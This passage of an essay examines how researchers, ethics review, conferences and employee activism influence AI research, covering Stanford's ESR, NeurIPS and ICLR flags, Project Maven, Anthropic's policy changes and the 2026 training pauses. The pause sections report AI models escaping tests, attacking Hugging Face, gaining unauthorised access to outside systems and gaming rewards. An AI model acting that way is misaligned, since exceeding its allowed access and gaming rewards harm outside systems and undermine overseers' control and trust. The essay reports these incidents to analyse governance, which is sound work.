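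One reply is that noticing a fault doesn't help if nobody fixes it. If managers fix only one in ten of the dangerous faults that staff report, the cautious people in the example raise the chance of a repair from 4% to 7%. They may also speed up the project by being good at their jobs, which could do more harm than the higher chance of a repair prevents. Several engineers told Widder and colleagues that managers had rejected their proposed fixes as too much work or irrelevant to the client.

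Researchers who stay in their jobs can sometimes change a project that worries them. One machine-learning researcher feared that police forces and border agencies would misuse a system for identifying people by their faces. He persuaded his managers to build one that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that they lacked the staff for the harder project, and played down his ethical worries. If he had resigned, his replacement might have built the original system.

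People who stay also have a motive to overestimate their influence, since the belief lets them keep their salary and a good conscience. A researcher can guard against this by writing down what she expects to change and by when, and asking someone outside the company to hold her to it. If she has changed nothing after a year, she has less reason to think that her presence makes the project safer. Resigning can also protect the public if it frees her to warn others about what she saw.

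### The dispute over stigma

Some people who think advanced AI could cause human extinction want society to treat building it as shameful. They argue that campaigners can't match the salaries at leading companies but can make the jobs less prestigious. They also think that years of friendly discussion with developers have not slowed the companies down, and that people who warn of extinction will seem insincere if they stay on good terms with those they hold responsible. Some of them would welcome back anyone who resigns and reveals what a company is doing.

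In the switching model, stigma reduces the advantage of the doubtful project. Unlike conscience, it could therefore lead people who are not worried about AI at all to switch projects, provided they care what their critics think.

Many critics of this approach agree that the work is dangerous. Some would condemn the work but not the people who do it, because someone who has been called evil has little reason to listen to her accusers or to change her mind gradually. Accusers can also be wrong about a person, and a damaged reputation is hard to repair. Advocates reply that companies are made up of individuals who accept large salaries for work they know to be risky, so blaming only "the industry" holds no individual responsible.

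They also disagree about who deserves the stigma. Some advocates would include company safety teams, because they think these teams make dangerous work look respectable. Others would limit it to the people directly responsible for advanced systems, so that it doesn't discourage work that reduces the risk. The public may not distinguish someone training the most powerful models from a safety researcher at the same company, or from someone developing self-driving cars.

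Harsh criticism can also backfire. Safety researchers inside the companies are among the staff most likely to talk to outside critics, and comparing them to history's worst criminals may end those conversations. Supporters of stigma can argue that offending a few people is worthwhile if many others decline to join. Neither side has measured these two effects.

Stigma may also drive out a company's most cautious researchers. Suppose 30 of its 100 researchers have friends who worry about AI, and that these 30 are also its most cautious. Stigma reduces the job's advantage by 3 for each of them and has no effect on the other 70. If advantages again run evenly from 0 to 10, nine people leave, all of them cautious. Once the company has replaced them with people who don't mind the stigma, only 21 of its 100 researchers are cautious. To avoid this, campaigners would need to reach the friends, families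 and professional heroes of the other 70.

There is limited evidence that a bad reputation keeps people away from a technology company. Haugen's remark suggests that Facebook's scandals made hiring harder, and in the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, fewer students had applied to Meta, its parent company, than to some of the other large companies. But Apple also had fewer applicants, so the scandals may not explain the difference. Company records would be more informative because they could show whether more people turned down job offers after a scandal than before it, and whether the same happened at competitors without one.

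## Ethics statements and review as conditions of funding and publication

Stigma only influences researchers who care what their critics think. Funders and conferences can help enforce professional norms among the others too, because almost every academic needs grants and publications. If a grant depends on an ethics review, a researcher who considers the review a waste of time still has to take part.

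However, the threat of losing a grant enforces only what reviewers ask for and can check. A researcher can write a page about risks in an afternoon, whereas replacing a dataset may take months, so a rule that demands only the page will mostly lead researchers to write one without changing their work. The changes reviewers can reasonably demand depend on when they see the project. Before funding, the researchers have only a plan and can still change the question or the data. Partway through, they have spent some of the money but know more about what they are building. By publication, they have usually finished, and reviewers can ask for extra tests or a safer release, or reject the paper.

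### Stanford's review before funding

Institutional review boards at American universities protect people who take part in research. Federal rules bar these boards from considering the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, and many AI projects have no human participants for a board to protect. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) reports that, of 22 countries surveyed, eight require ethics committees to consider effects on society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it.

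Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how they designed it and ran it for a year with one of the university's main funders of AI research. It has five steps:

1. Researchers submit a statement of a page or more with their grant proposal. They describe the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then give principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
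2. The funder judges scientific merit as usual and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two members of a panel from departments such as computer science, philosophy and medicine read each proposal. They write comments for the researchers and privately rate their own concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel discusses the proposals that worry it most. It clears some proposals immediately and asks the other researchers to respond. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this exchange takes one to two weeks, and the researchers add their replies and any new commitments to the original statement.
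5. The panel makes a recommendation, and the funder releases the money only after the review is complete. The funder keeps the final decision.

The requirement to explain the design came from experience. In early versions, applicants named possible harms and then argued that they were unlikely.

One of the larger projects proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether a system that aimed to keep students enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the system on diverse groups of students, both of which affect what it builds. Another team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, which employers could use to monitor their staff. After two rounds of discussion, it promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That promise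 mainly affects what the team writes, although its papers might influence others who build such sensors.

### How much the review changed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked applicants for further exchange on 16 of them, including all six for large grants. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

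In a survey afterwards, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their project. Stanford gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which is consistent with 15 of 26 respondents. The respondents came from 23 of the 35 seed projects. The survey excluded the large grants, which had all gone through the further exchange, so it missed some of the projects the panel had examined most closely.

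"Influenced" can mean very little, and the interviews suggest a more modest effect. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had made. One was reorganising a study of well-being in buildings to make privacy its main question, and another had changed how the team worked with local experts. Six more had barely started their projects but expected the review to affect them. Five saw no change. The last said the panel's comments on data collection might have made a difference if the team had not already collected the data.

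Even the four concrete changes were reported by the researchers themselves. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes or behaviour before the review, and that a few people had applied to the programme because it included a review. On the other hand, the interviews took place too early to include changes that researchers made later.

There is better evidence that the review raised awareness. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists pointed out ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned, and eight interviewees said the process had given them new issues to think about. An engineer recalled a team spending two hours imagining bad uses of its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. The review worked there as a professional norm is supposed to, affecting the team before any panellist had read its statement.

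In a letter, the ESR's staff and Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that funds the research, reported that the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million by November 2024. Bias came up as a risk in 80% of projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. These figures don't measure how many projects changed their designs. The letter also claims that the process influences researchers' later projects, but gives no measurements.

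The letter describes a team that planned an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. While using the examples in the ESR's instructions, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists and found the existing guidance inadequate. They voluntarily went back to the ESR, which began developing a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers became more concerned, but the letter reports new safeguards and no decision to drop the algorithm.

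Stanford may now have enough cases for a better test. The panel uses its concern ratings to help decide which researchers must respond, so an evaluator could compare projects just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should be about equally risky. If published research from the projects above the cut-off departed further from the original plans, the most likely reason would be the extra exchange with the panel. However, few of the 160 proposals would be near the cut-off, and the comparison would test only the effect of that exchange, since every applicant writes a statement.

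A researcher who dislikes the panel's demands can also look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues mention this to show that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom, but it means that the ESR can't stop a project that another funder will support. Review by a very large funder is harder to avoid. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues, at least two independent experts screened many proposals, and serious cases received a deeper assessment.

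### Review while the work continues

A research plan that looked harmless at first may become worrying within a year, for instance because a model does something its makers did not expect. American review boards deal with this by requiring researchers to amend their protocols when the design changes and by having approval expire after a fixed period, such as three years. Bernstein and colleagues planned a lighter version for the ESR, with a brief update in each project's annual report to the funder. Such an update would influence researchers most if the next year's funding depended on it.

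Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that some researchers treat advance approval as a "tick box" exercise, and they want reviewers to look back at studies as well. Reviewers can then find out whether the researchers kept their commitments, which nobody can know when the grant begins. But a retrospective review can't undo harm a study has already done, so it influences a project only if the researchers expect it and care about the result.

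Another option is to put an ethicist on the team. The ethicist hears about decisions as they come up and doesn't depend on the researchers to report them, but usually has no power to stop anything.

### Impact statements and ethics review at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) compiles all 1,898 statements and compares them by subject, region and type of employer. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analyses a sample of 300 more closely, including whether authors described consequences as good or bad, how specific and certain they were, and what they recommended to reduce harm. They wrote about subjects including bias, privacy, jobs and the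 environment.

These studies can show which consequences authors were able or willing to name. They are poor evidence of whether the requirement changed any research, because authors normally write such statements after finishing their experiments. Authors who recommend safeguards may also be asking other people to adopt them. Detecting a change in the research would require comparing work from before and after the rule, or comparing it with work submitted to a conference that had no such rule.

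NeurIPS adopted new ethics guidelines in 2021. That year it accepted several papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds. Conditional acceptance gives reviewers more influence than a required statement does, because authors must satisfy them to be published.

A checklist has since taken over much of the statement's role. In 2025, NeurIPS told authors that they did not need a section called "broader impacts", but its checklist asks them to consider possible harms from their technology when it works as intended, when it gives wrong results and when someone misuses it. NeurIPS says it will reject papers without the checklist before review. Judging whether the answers are good requires knowledge of the subject, unlike spotting a missing checklist.

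The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 includes a code of ethics for submitted papers, which covers how researchers carry out their work and its broader effects on society and the environment. Reviewers can flag a paper for separate ethics review. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, according to its call for ethics reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026). A paper's authors and main reviewers see the anonymous ethics reviews, and the authors can choose to publish them if the paper is accepted.

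### What authors did after a rejection

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used this record to see whether ethics flags have a lasting effect. They found flags on 2,498 of 47,893 submissions. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 of those to a later public version.

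In 217 of the 446 cases (49%), the authors had made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 (34%) they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. In the remaining 76 (17%) they had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing names from data, obtaining consent or testing for safety.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full reviews of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Only three of the 25 researchers the team invited agreed to an interview. One compared peer review to a "coin flip" and had rewritten the abstract and introduction but left the methods essentially unchanged.

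This is what we would expect if the flags gave authors an outside incentive without changing what they wanted. Authors agreed with the reviewers while it could help them, and most lost interest once it couldn't. But the 17% does not measure how much of all flagged research ethics review changed, because the study did not follow the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected by ICLR nor withdrawn, where the incentive may have worked best. It also could not identify authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. If a tenth of the 1,411 untraced papers were abandoned for that reason, those 141 projects would outnumber the 76 that changed.

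Some flags may also have been mistaken. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers raised the concern, and in six of the 25 cases the authors already followed the practice in question. But some of the 76 teams might have improved their methods without a flag. Comparing their papers with similar unflagged ones would show how often that happens.

Authors can also resubmit a flagged paper. If each set of reviewers has an even chance of noticing a problem, an author who submits the same paper three times has about an 88% chance that at least one set will miss it. Nishi and colleagues therefore want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier flags. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without seeing the first verdict. A conference could check these disclosures against ICLR's public reviews, but it would have to trust authors of papers first sent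 to NeurIPS, which keeps its flags private. Publishing every flag would solve this, but it would also expose authors whose reviewers were wrong.

### Routine text and what it is good for

A common objection to required statements is that authors will learn to write bland paragraphs that satisfy the rule. Research funding already encourages a similar habit. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders tend to ask about public benefit and societal needs, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

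*Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (Jackson and Scott, 2026) describes "sidepromising", in which researchers develop a harmful technology, justify it with benefits that may never arrive, and minimise or ignore the harms. Its main example is search and rescue, a phrase that appears in 155 papers from one leading robotics conference over 20 years. Many such projects deal only with searching, and a drone that can find an injured hiker can also be used to find people to shoot. One set of training images for search and rescue includes people who are running or seem to be hiding under cars. Jackson and Scott think people who need both military money and their colleagues' approval can easily deceive themselves, and they do not accuse researchers of lying.

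The examples are persuasive, but Jackson and Scott chose them to illustrate the problem, and their count includes papers that mention rescue only in passing. They also didn't compare papers written under a rule like the NeurIPS checklist with papers written without one. Their evidence therefore shows that sidepromising exists, but it doesn't show that required statements fail to reduce it. They approve of the checklist's questions about harm and want reviewers to judge papers on the answers.

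The ESR provides more direct evidence for the objection. Its early applicants played down risks even when asked about them on the form. One later team argued that authoritarian governments already had better data for surveillance than its satellite project would give them. The panel replied that naming a danger was not enough and suggested further steps, but let the project go ahead without requiring an answer. Another researcher found the final round of questions "a little bit like busy work" because answering them would not change the design.

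But routine text can still be useful. People who read dozens of statements learn which problems keep coming up, and the ESR put the most common ones from its first year into the instructions for its second. Such examples helped the chemistry team notice the danger in its own project. What the readers learn helps later applicants even if the first year's statements changed nothing. If researchers who applied a second time left fewer risks for the panel to find, that would be stronger evidence of learning.

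Routine statements also leave a record. Ashurst and colleagues could compare subjects and employers only because everyone had to write a statement, and Nishi and colleagues needed ICLR's records to expose empty concessions. Jackson and Scott suggest a more ambitious use of the record, requiring authors who promise a benefit to cite evidence of it within, say, eight years. Otherwise, the publisher would remove the claim or add a note that the benefit had not appeared.

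Conferences on language processing have started to make more of this record public. ACL Rolling Review, which organises their peer review, says their shared checklist is largely based on the one NeurIPS used in 2021. Accepted papers have carried the completed checklist as an appendix since the 2025 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can now look for careless or copied answers. Publicity could also make authors more guarded, since critics can easily quote a frank admission of possible harm.

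### Early and late review compared

In the earlier example, a team plans to train a face-recognition model on photographs from dating websites. An ethics panel that sees the proposal can ask for a dataset whose subjects gave consent, which delays the team by a few weeks. Conference reviewers see the paper two years later, after the team has trained the model. They can reject the paper or ask the team not to release the model, but they are too late to prevent the use of the photographs.

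| | Before funding | During the work | At publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can still change | The question, the data, the partners or the whole project | Remaining experiments and safeguards | Wording, extra tests, and access to data and models |
| What reviewers can withhold | The grant | The next payment or renewed approval | Publication at that venue |
| What reviewers know | Only the plan | Early results | The methods and results, but not most later uses |
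| How researchers can avoid it | Apply to another funder | Fail to report a change | Submit elsewhere or post the paper online |

Ethics review at the funding stage is more likely than conference review to affect which projects researchers choose. But a panel that reads a proposal for a better image classifier can only guess what the classifier will be able to do or who will want it. Conference reviewers can examine the finished system and may find that it reveals personal data from its training set. Removing that data before release prevents harm, even though the project stays the same.

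A late review can also influence early decisions if researchers expect it. A team that knows a conference will reject papers based on data collected without consent has a reason to get consent at the start. The strength of this deterrent depends on how often conferences enforce the rule, and one rejection on ethical grounds in 2021 was probably not enough to deter many authors. A clear ban on a particular practice should deter more than a general request to consider harms, because authors can tell beforehand whether their work would break the ban.

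Nishi and colleagues recommend requiring researchers to make an early ethics submission before they can submit a full paper. This would combine the two approaches, since conference reviewers could compare the finished work with what the researchers had promised. It would also take a lot of work. The ESR handled 41 proposals in its first year, whereas ICLR received nearly 48,000 submissions in six years. Bernstein and colleagues thought staff or junior researchers could screen out about half of the ESR's proposals before the faculty panel saw them, but even that would leave a large conference with thousands of plans to read. Conferences could start with a few kinds of research, such as projects that collect personal data.

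Individual reviewers can try to enforce a norm even when no conference has a rule. Jackson and Scott describe a 2020 campaign, "No Justice, No Robots", in which over 100 roboticists pledged not to help carry out or publish robotics or AI research done with the police, or accept funding to develop such technology for police use. The pledge covers the signers' choice of projects and also their work as reviewers and editors. If a signer declines to review a paper on police robots, another reviewer will probably take it. If she reviews the paper and rejects it because of who the authors worked with, she is judging their cause, which is what Ruina objected to in the SDI boycott. A published conference rule is fairer to the authors because they can read it before they start the project.

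## Employee and company commitments and the direction of AI research

Funders and conferences have little power over research that a company pays for itself and never publishes. Inside a company, managers decide which models to train and which contracts to accept. A researcher who objects to a project can refuse to work on it. She can rarely stop it alone, but a large group of employees sometimes can.

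### How employees gain influence

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) explains employees' influence on their company as bargaining power. Each side in a dispute has more power if it can make disagreement harmful to the other side and can withstand the harm to itself. Employees with scarce skills can hurt the company by resigning, because it can't easily replace them. They can also embarrass it in public, which may drive away customers and recruits.

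Suppose a military contract would earn a company $10 million, and a hundred specialists threaten to resign over it. Managers expect ten to leave, and replacing each would cost $400,000. The expected cost is $4 million, so the company keeps the contract. If newspapers then report the dispute and managers expect to lose another $8 million in business, the expected cost rises to $12 million, and the company would save money by dropping the contract. If the contract were worth $500 million, the company would keep it despite the same protest.

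A threat to resign is more believable when employees know how many of their colleagues agree with them. A petition can create this common knowledge, and it also shows managers that the objectors have found each other. Belfield notes that technology workers can organise through their employers' own mailing lists and chat rooms.

Researchers can also put pressure on an institution that doesn't employ them. In April 2018, 50 people promised to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The signers had threatened a specific loss, and they could call off the boycott once KAIST gave them an assurance. But it is unclear from Belfield's account whether KAIST changed its plans or only explained them.

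### Project Maven

In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI for drone surveillance. About 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published AI principles. The principles listed weapons under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). They also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

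The employees' protest probably caused Google to leave Maven, though press coverage must have helped. The company changed course within three months of the project becoming public, and EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) describes Google's AI principles as a response to the outcry.

Other campaigns achieved less. Employees of Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce also wrote open letters in 2018, during a dispute over technology companies' work for American immigration and border agencies, but Belfield does not count these among the clear successes. Anyone who looked only at Maven would therefore overestimate the power of petitions.

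In August 2018, Google's employees learned of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and wrote another open letter. Two of them complained that protesting against one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". A written policy that ruled out a whole class of projects could spare employees this effort, if the company kept to it.

Google kept its policy on weapons for nearly seven years and removed it on 4 February 2025. In a new section, it promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence instead (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). According to Bicheno (2025), in *If you don't like Google's AI principles… well, it has others*, Google said that AI had evolved rapidly since 2018 and that democracies should lead its development. The change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. That timing suggests a political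 motive but doesn't prove one.

Google's removal of its limit on weapons work doesn't show that it now builds weapons, and the old policy may have kept some researchers off military projects for years. But Google's managers had written the limit and could delete it. A clause in employment contracts that let staff refuse weapons work would have been harder to withdraw without their agreement. The new wording calls for appropriate oversight, which also makes a breach harder to identify, because people can disagree more easily about whether oversight is appropriate than about whether something is a weapon.

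### What has changed since Belfield's analysis

In 2020 Belfield thought most conditions favoured AI workers. Their employers needed highly skilled people to keep products running, and many depended on the goodwill of consumers. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public.

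He expected universities to train many more specialists, which would weaken each one's position unless demand grew as fast. He also wondered whether newcomers would share the values of researchers who had met at the same small conferences for years.

AI may now be a greater threat to employees' bargaining power than new graduates are. "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, states that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A resignation harms a company less if its models can do much of the work of the person who left. Until then, the few employees who can direct and check those models might become more valuable and gain bargaining power.

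At least one company has loosened the speech restrictions that worried Belfield. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. It also lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously.

The 2026 letter doesn't fit Belfield's model of employees bargaining with managers, because some of the most senior managers signed it. Their support made signing safer for junior staff. It also made a signature weaker evidence of dissent, since an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. The signers wanted to influence the US government, which doesn't depend on their labour the way Google did in 2018.

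### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic also dropped a promise, as Google did with its weapons policy. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was a pledge because it concerned Anthropic's own conduct.

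Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. It argued mainly that if one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards determine how fast AI develops, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change in a post. It had found capability thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Longer studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described the strictest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

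The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. It must delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies if two competitors have models as capable as Anthropic's and only one of them has contained that risk.

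This resembles a pledge that takes effect only once enough people sign, and it protects Anthropic from slowing down alone. But the public would most want a company to keep its promise when several companies are racing and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic says it had hoped governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time models became this capable. That hope may explain why it made the promise in 2023, when it already had competitors.

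The old policy seems to have influenced research, even though Anthropic later dropped the promise to pause. The company says the policy pushed staff to develop better classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and it might have built the classifiers anyway to avoid a scandal. Still, managers have a strong reason to assign people to a safeguard when it must be ready before a product can launch.

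### The pauses of summer 2026

Five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, it and OpenAI both paused some of their training. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared at about the same time and had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The order of events makes it doubtful that employees persuaded their companies to slow down.

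| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month |
| July | OpenAI's models break out of a test and attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI immediately halts some research runs |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports that its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents |
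| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its Astra model may have critical cyber capabilities, and slows its development |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses that it paused some tests and training |

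The pauses covered only part of each company's work, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI said it paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. It wanted time to isolate its systems better and monitor its models more closely.

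Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments, the simulated settings where models practise. In Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said that pausing some training gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run.

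### The letter, the incidents and outside pressure

OpenAI's first halt came before the letter was published, so the published letter can't have caused it. The company says that "immediately following" the Hugging Face incident, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On the day the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the company had already paused its testing, The Standard reports.

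Employees could still have influenced OpenAI before the letter's publication. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so managers knew about it during drafting. Neither company gave the exact date its pause in reinforcement learning began. For Anthropic in particular, the dates alone can't rule out some influence from the letter.

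What the companies paused is better evidence, and it suggests that they were responding to the incidents rather than the letter. They stopped the kinds of work in which models had escaped or might escape, and resumed much of it once they had added monitoring and stronger barriers. The letter only asks the US government to help develop the tools for slowing down, so a company could agree to everything in it without stopping any training runs.

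Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to investigate, and it then reported that its own models had gained access to outside systems. The letter has no role in this account. When Anthropic mentions the letter in its post, it treats coordination between companies as separate from the safety measures it had taken itself.

A comparison between companies suggests the same conclusion. Employees of Google and Meta also signed the letter, but Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic was only the second leading laboratory to reveal a pause. The two that had revealed pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also the two whose models had broken into outside systems. The comparison is rough, because Google and Meta may have paused work without announcing it, and the letter may have had more support at OpenAI and Anthropic.

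Outside pressure probably mattered too. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked the release of new models from both companies on national security grounds, and they complied voluntarily until it reversed the orders. In August the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). A company in that position has a reason to show that it can control its models. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the administration about its plans to delay Astra, though a White House official said it did so voluntarily.

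This pressure seems more likely to explain why the companies delayed releases and publicised their pauses than why they stopped particular training runs. OpenAI had to secure its systems after the attack, with or without scrutiny from regulators. Its stated reasons are partly self-serving, since a company would rather present a pause as responsible than as forced, but they fit the timing of the pause and the work OpenAI stopped.

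Anthropic had also interrupted training before the summer, without a public letter or a break-in. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than its staff could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. The company was already willing to delay some work when it found a specific fault, so the letter is even less necessary to explain the summer pause.

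The incidents were therefore most likely the main cause of the summer pauses, and government pressure plausibly contributed. There is little evidence that the letter caused the pauses. It may have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed it, valued it for creating common knowledge about the possible need to coordinate. That could influence later decisions, but signing didn't require agreement on what to do next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signer at Google, Danny Sawyer, thought deliberate pacing was extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

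### October to December 2026

OpenAI again stopped work after an incident in September, pausing the training and evaluation of most of its capable models. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, an internal model had bypassed safeguards to get unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic's next delay is harder to explain. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*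 (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.

In February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. In November it delayed a model because it considered its safeguards inadequate, which is close to what the promise would have required. A company can evidently do this without a pledge. But Anthropic now decides case by case what standard to apply and when to resume, and nobody could have accused it of breaking its word if it had gone ahead in November.

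Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay changed, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started the delayed work. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. However, smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei also said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

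Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This is much closer to the July letter's concern than the summer pauses were, because it directly slows the use of AI to improve AI. The promise is specific and covers a set length of time, so an evaluator with access to the company's records could check it.

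The letter might have contributed to this decision by making the idea respectable. But the selection effect applies here too, because Amodei signed the letter and runs the company, so his own concern could explain both his signature and the waiting period. The summer's incidents may also have raised his standards, though none of them directly caused the November delay.

Critics suspect commercial motives. A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites an editor at the news site Semafor who thinks a slowdown would suit the companies, because each more powerful model costs more to build and investors want profits. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November. Others accuse Anthropic of seeking regulations that would protect it from smaller competitors. A commercial motive wouldn't make the delay less real, but the delay would then be weak evidence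 of what Anthropic will do when caution is unprofitable.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. They also called for common standards so that careful companies don't lose out to faster ones. Their proposal, like the July letter's, is for a rule that binds everyone.

### How much research is about safety

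A pause changes when a company does its research, but may not affect what the research is about. To find out whether the field's direction has changed, we need to track how its papers, people and money are divided among subjects over time.

The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about AI safety. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over that period, but other AI research also grew quickly, so safety's share of articles may have stayed similar.

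Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, around 600 of them on technical research and the rest on subjects such as policy. He counted people at organisations and company teams that focus on safety, but not researchers who work on it occasionally. Belfield cited estimates of the total number of people in AI that range from 22,400 to 300,000, so the 600 technical researchers would make up between 0.2% and 2.7% of the field. Those totals are several years older than McAleese's count, so both percentages are probably too high.

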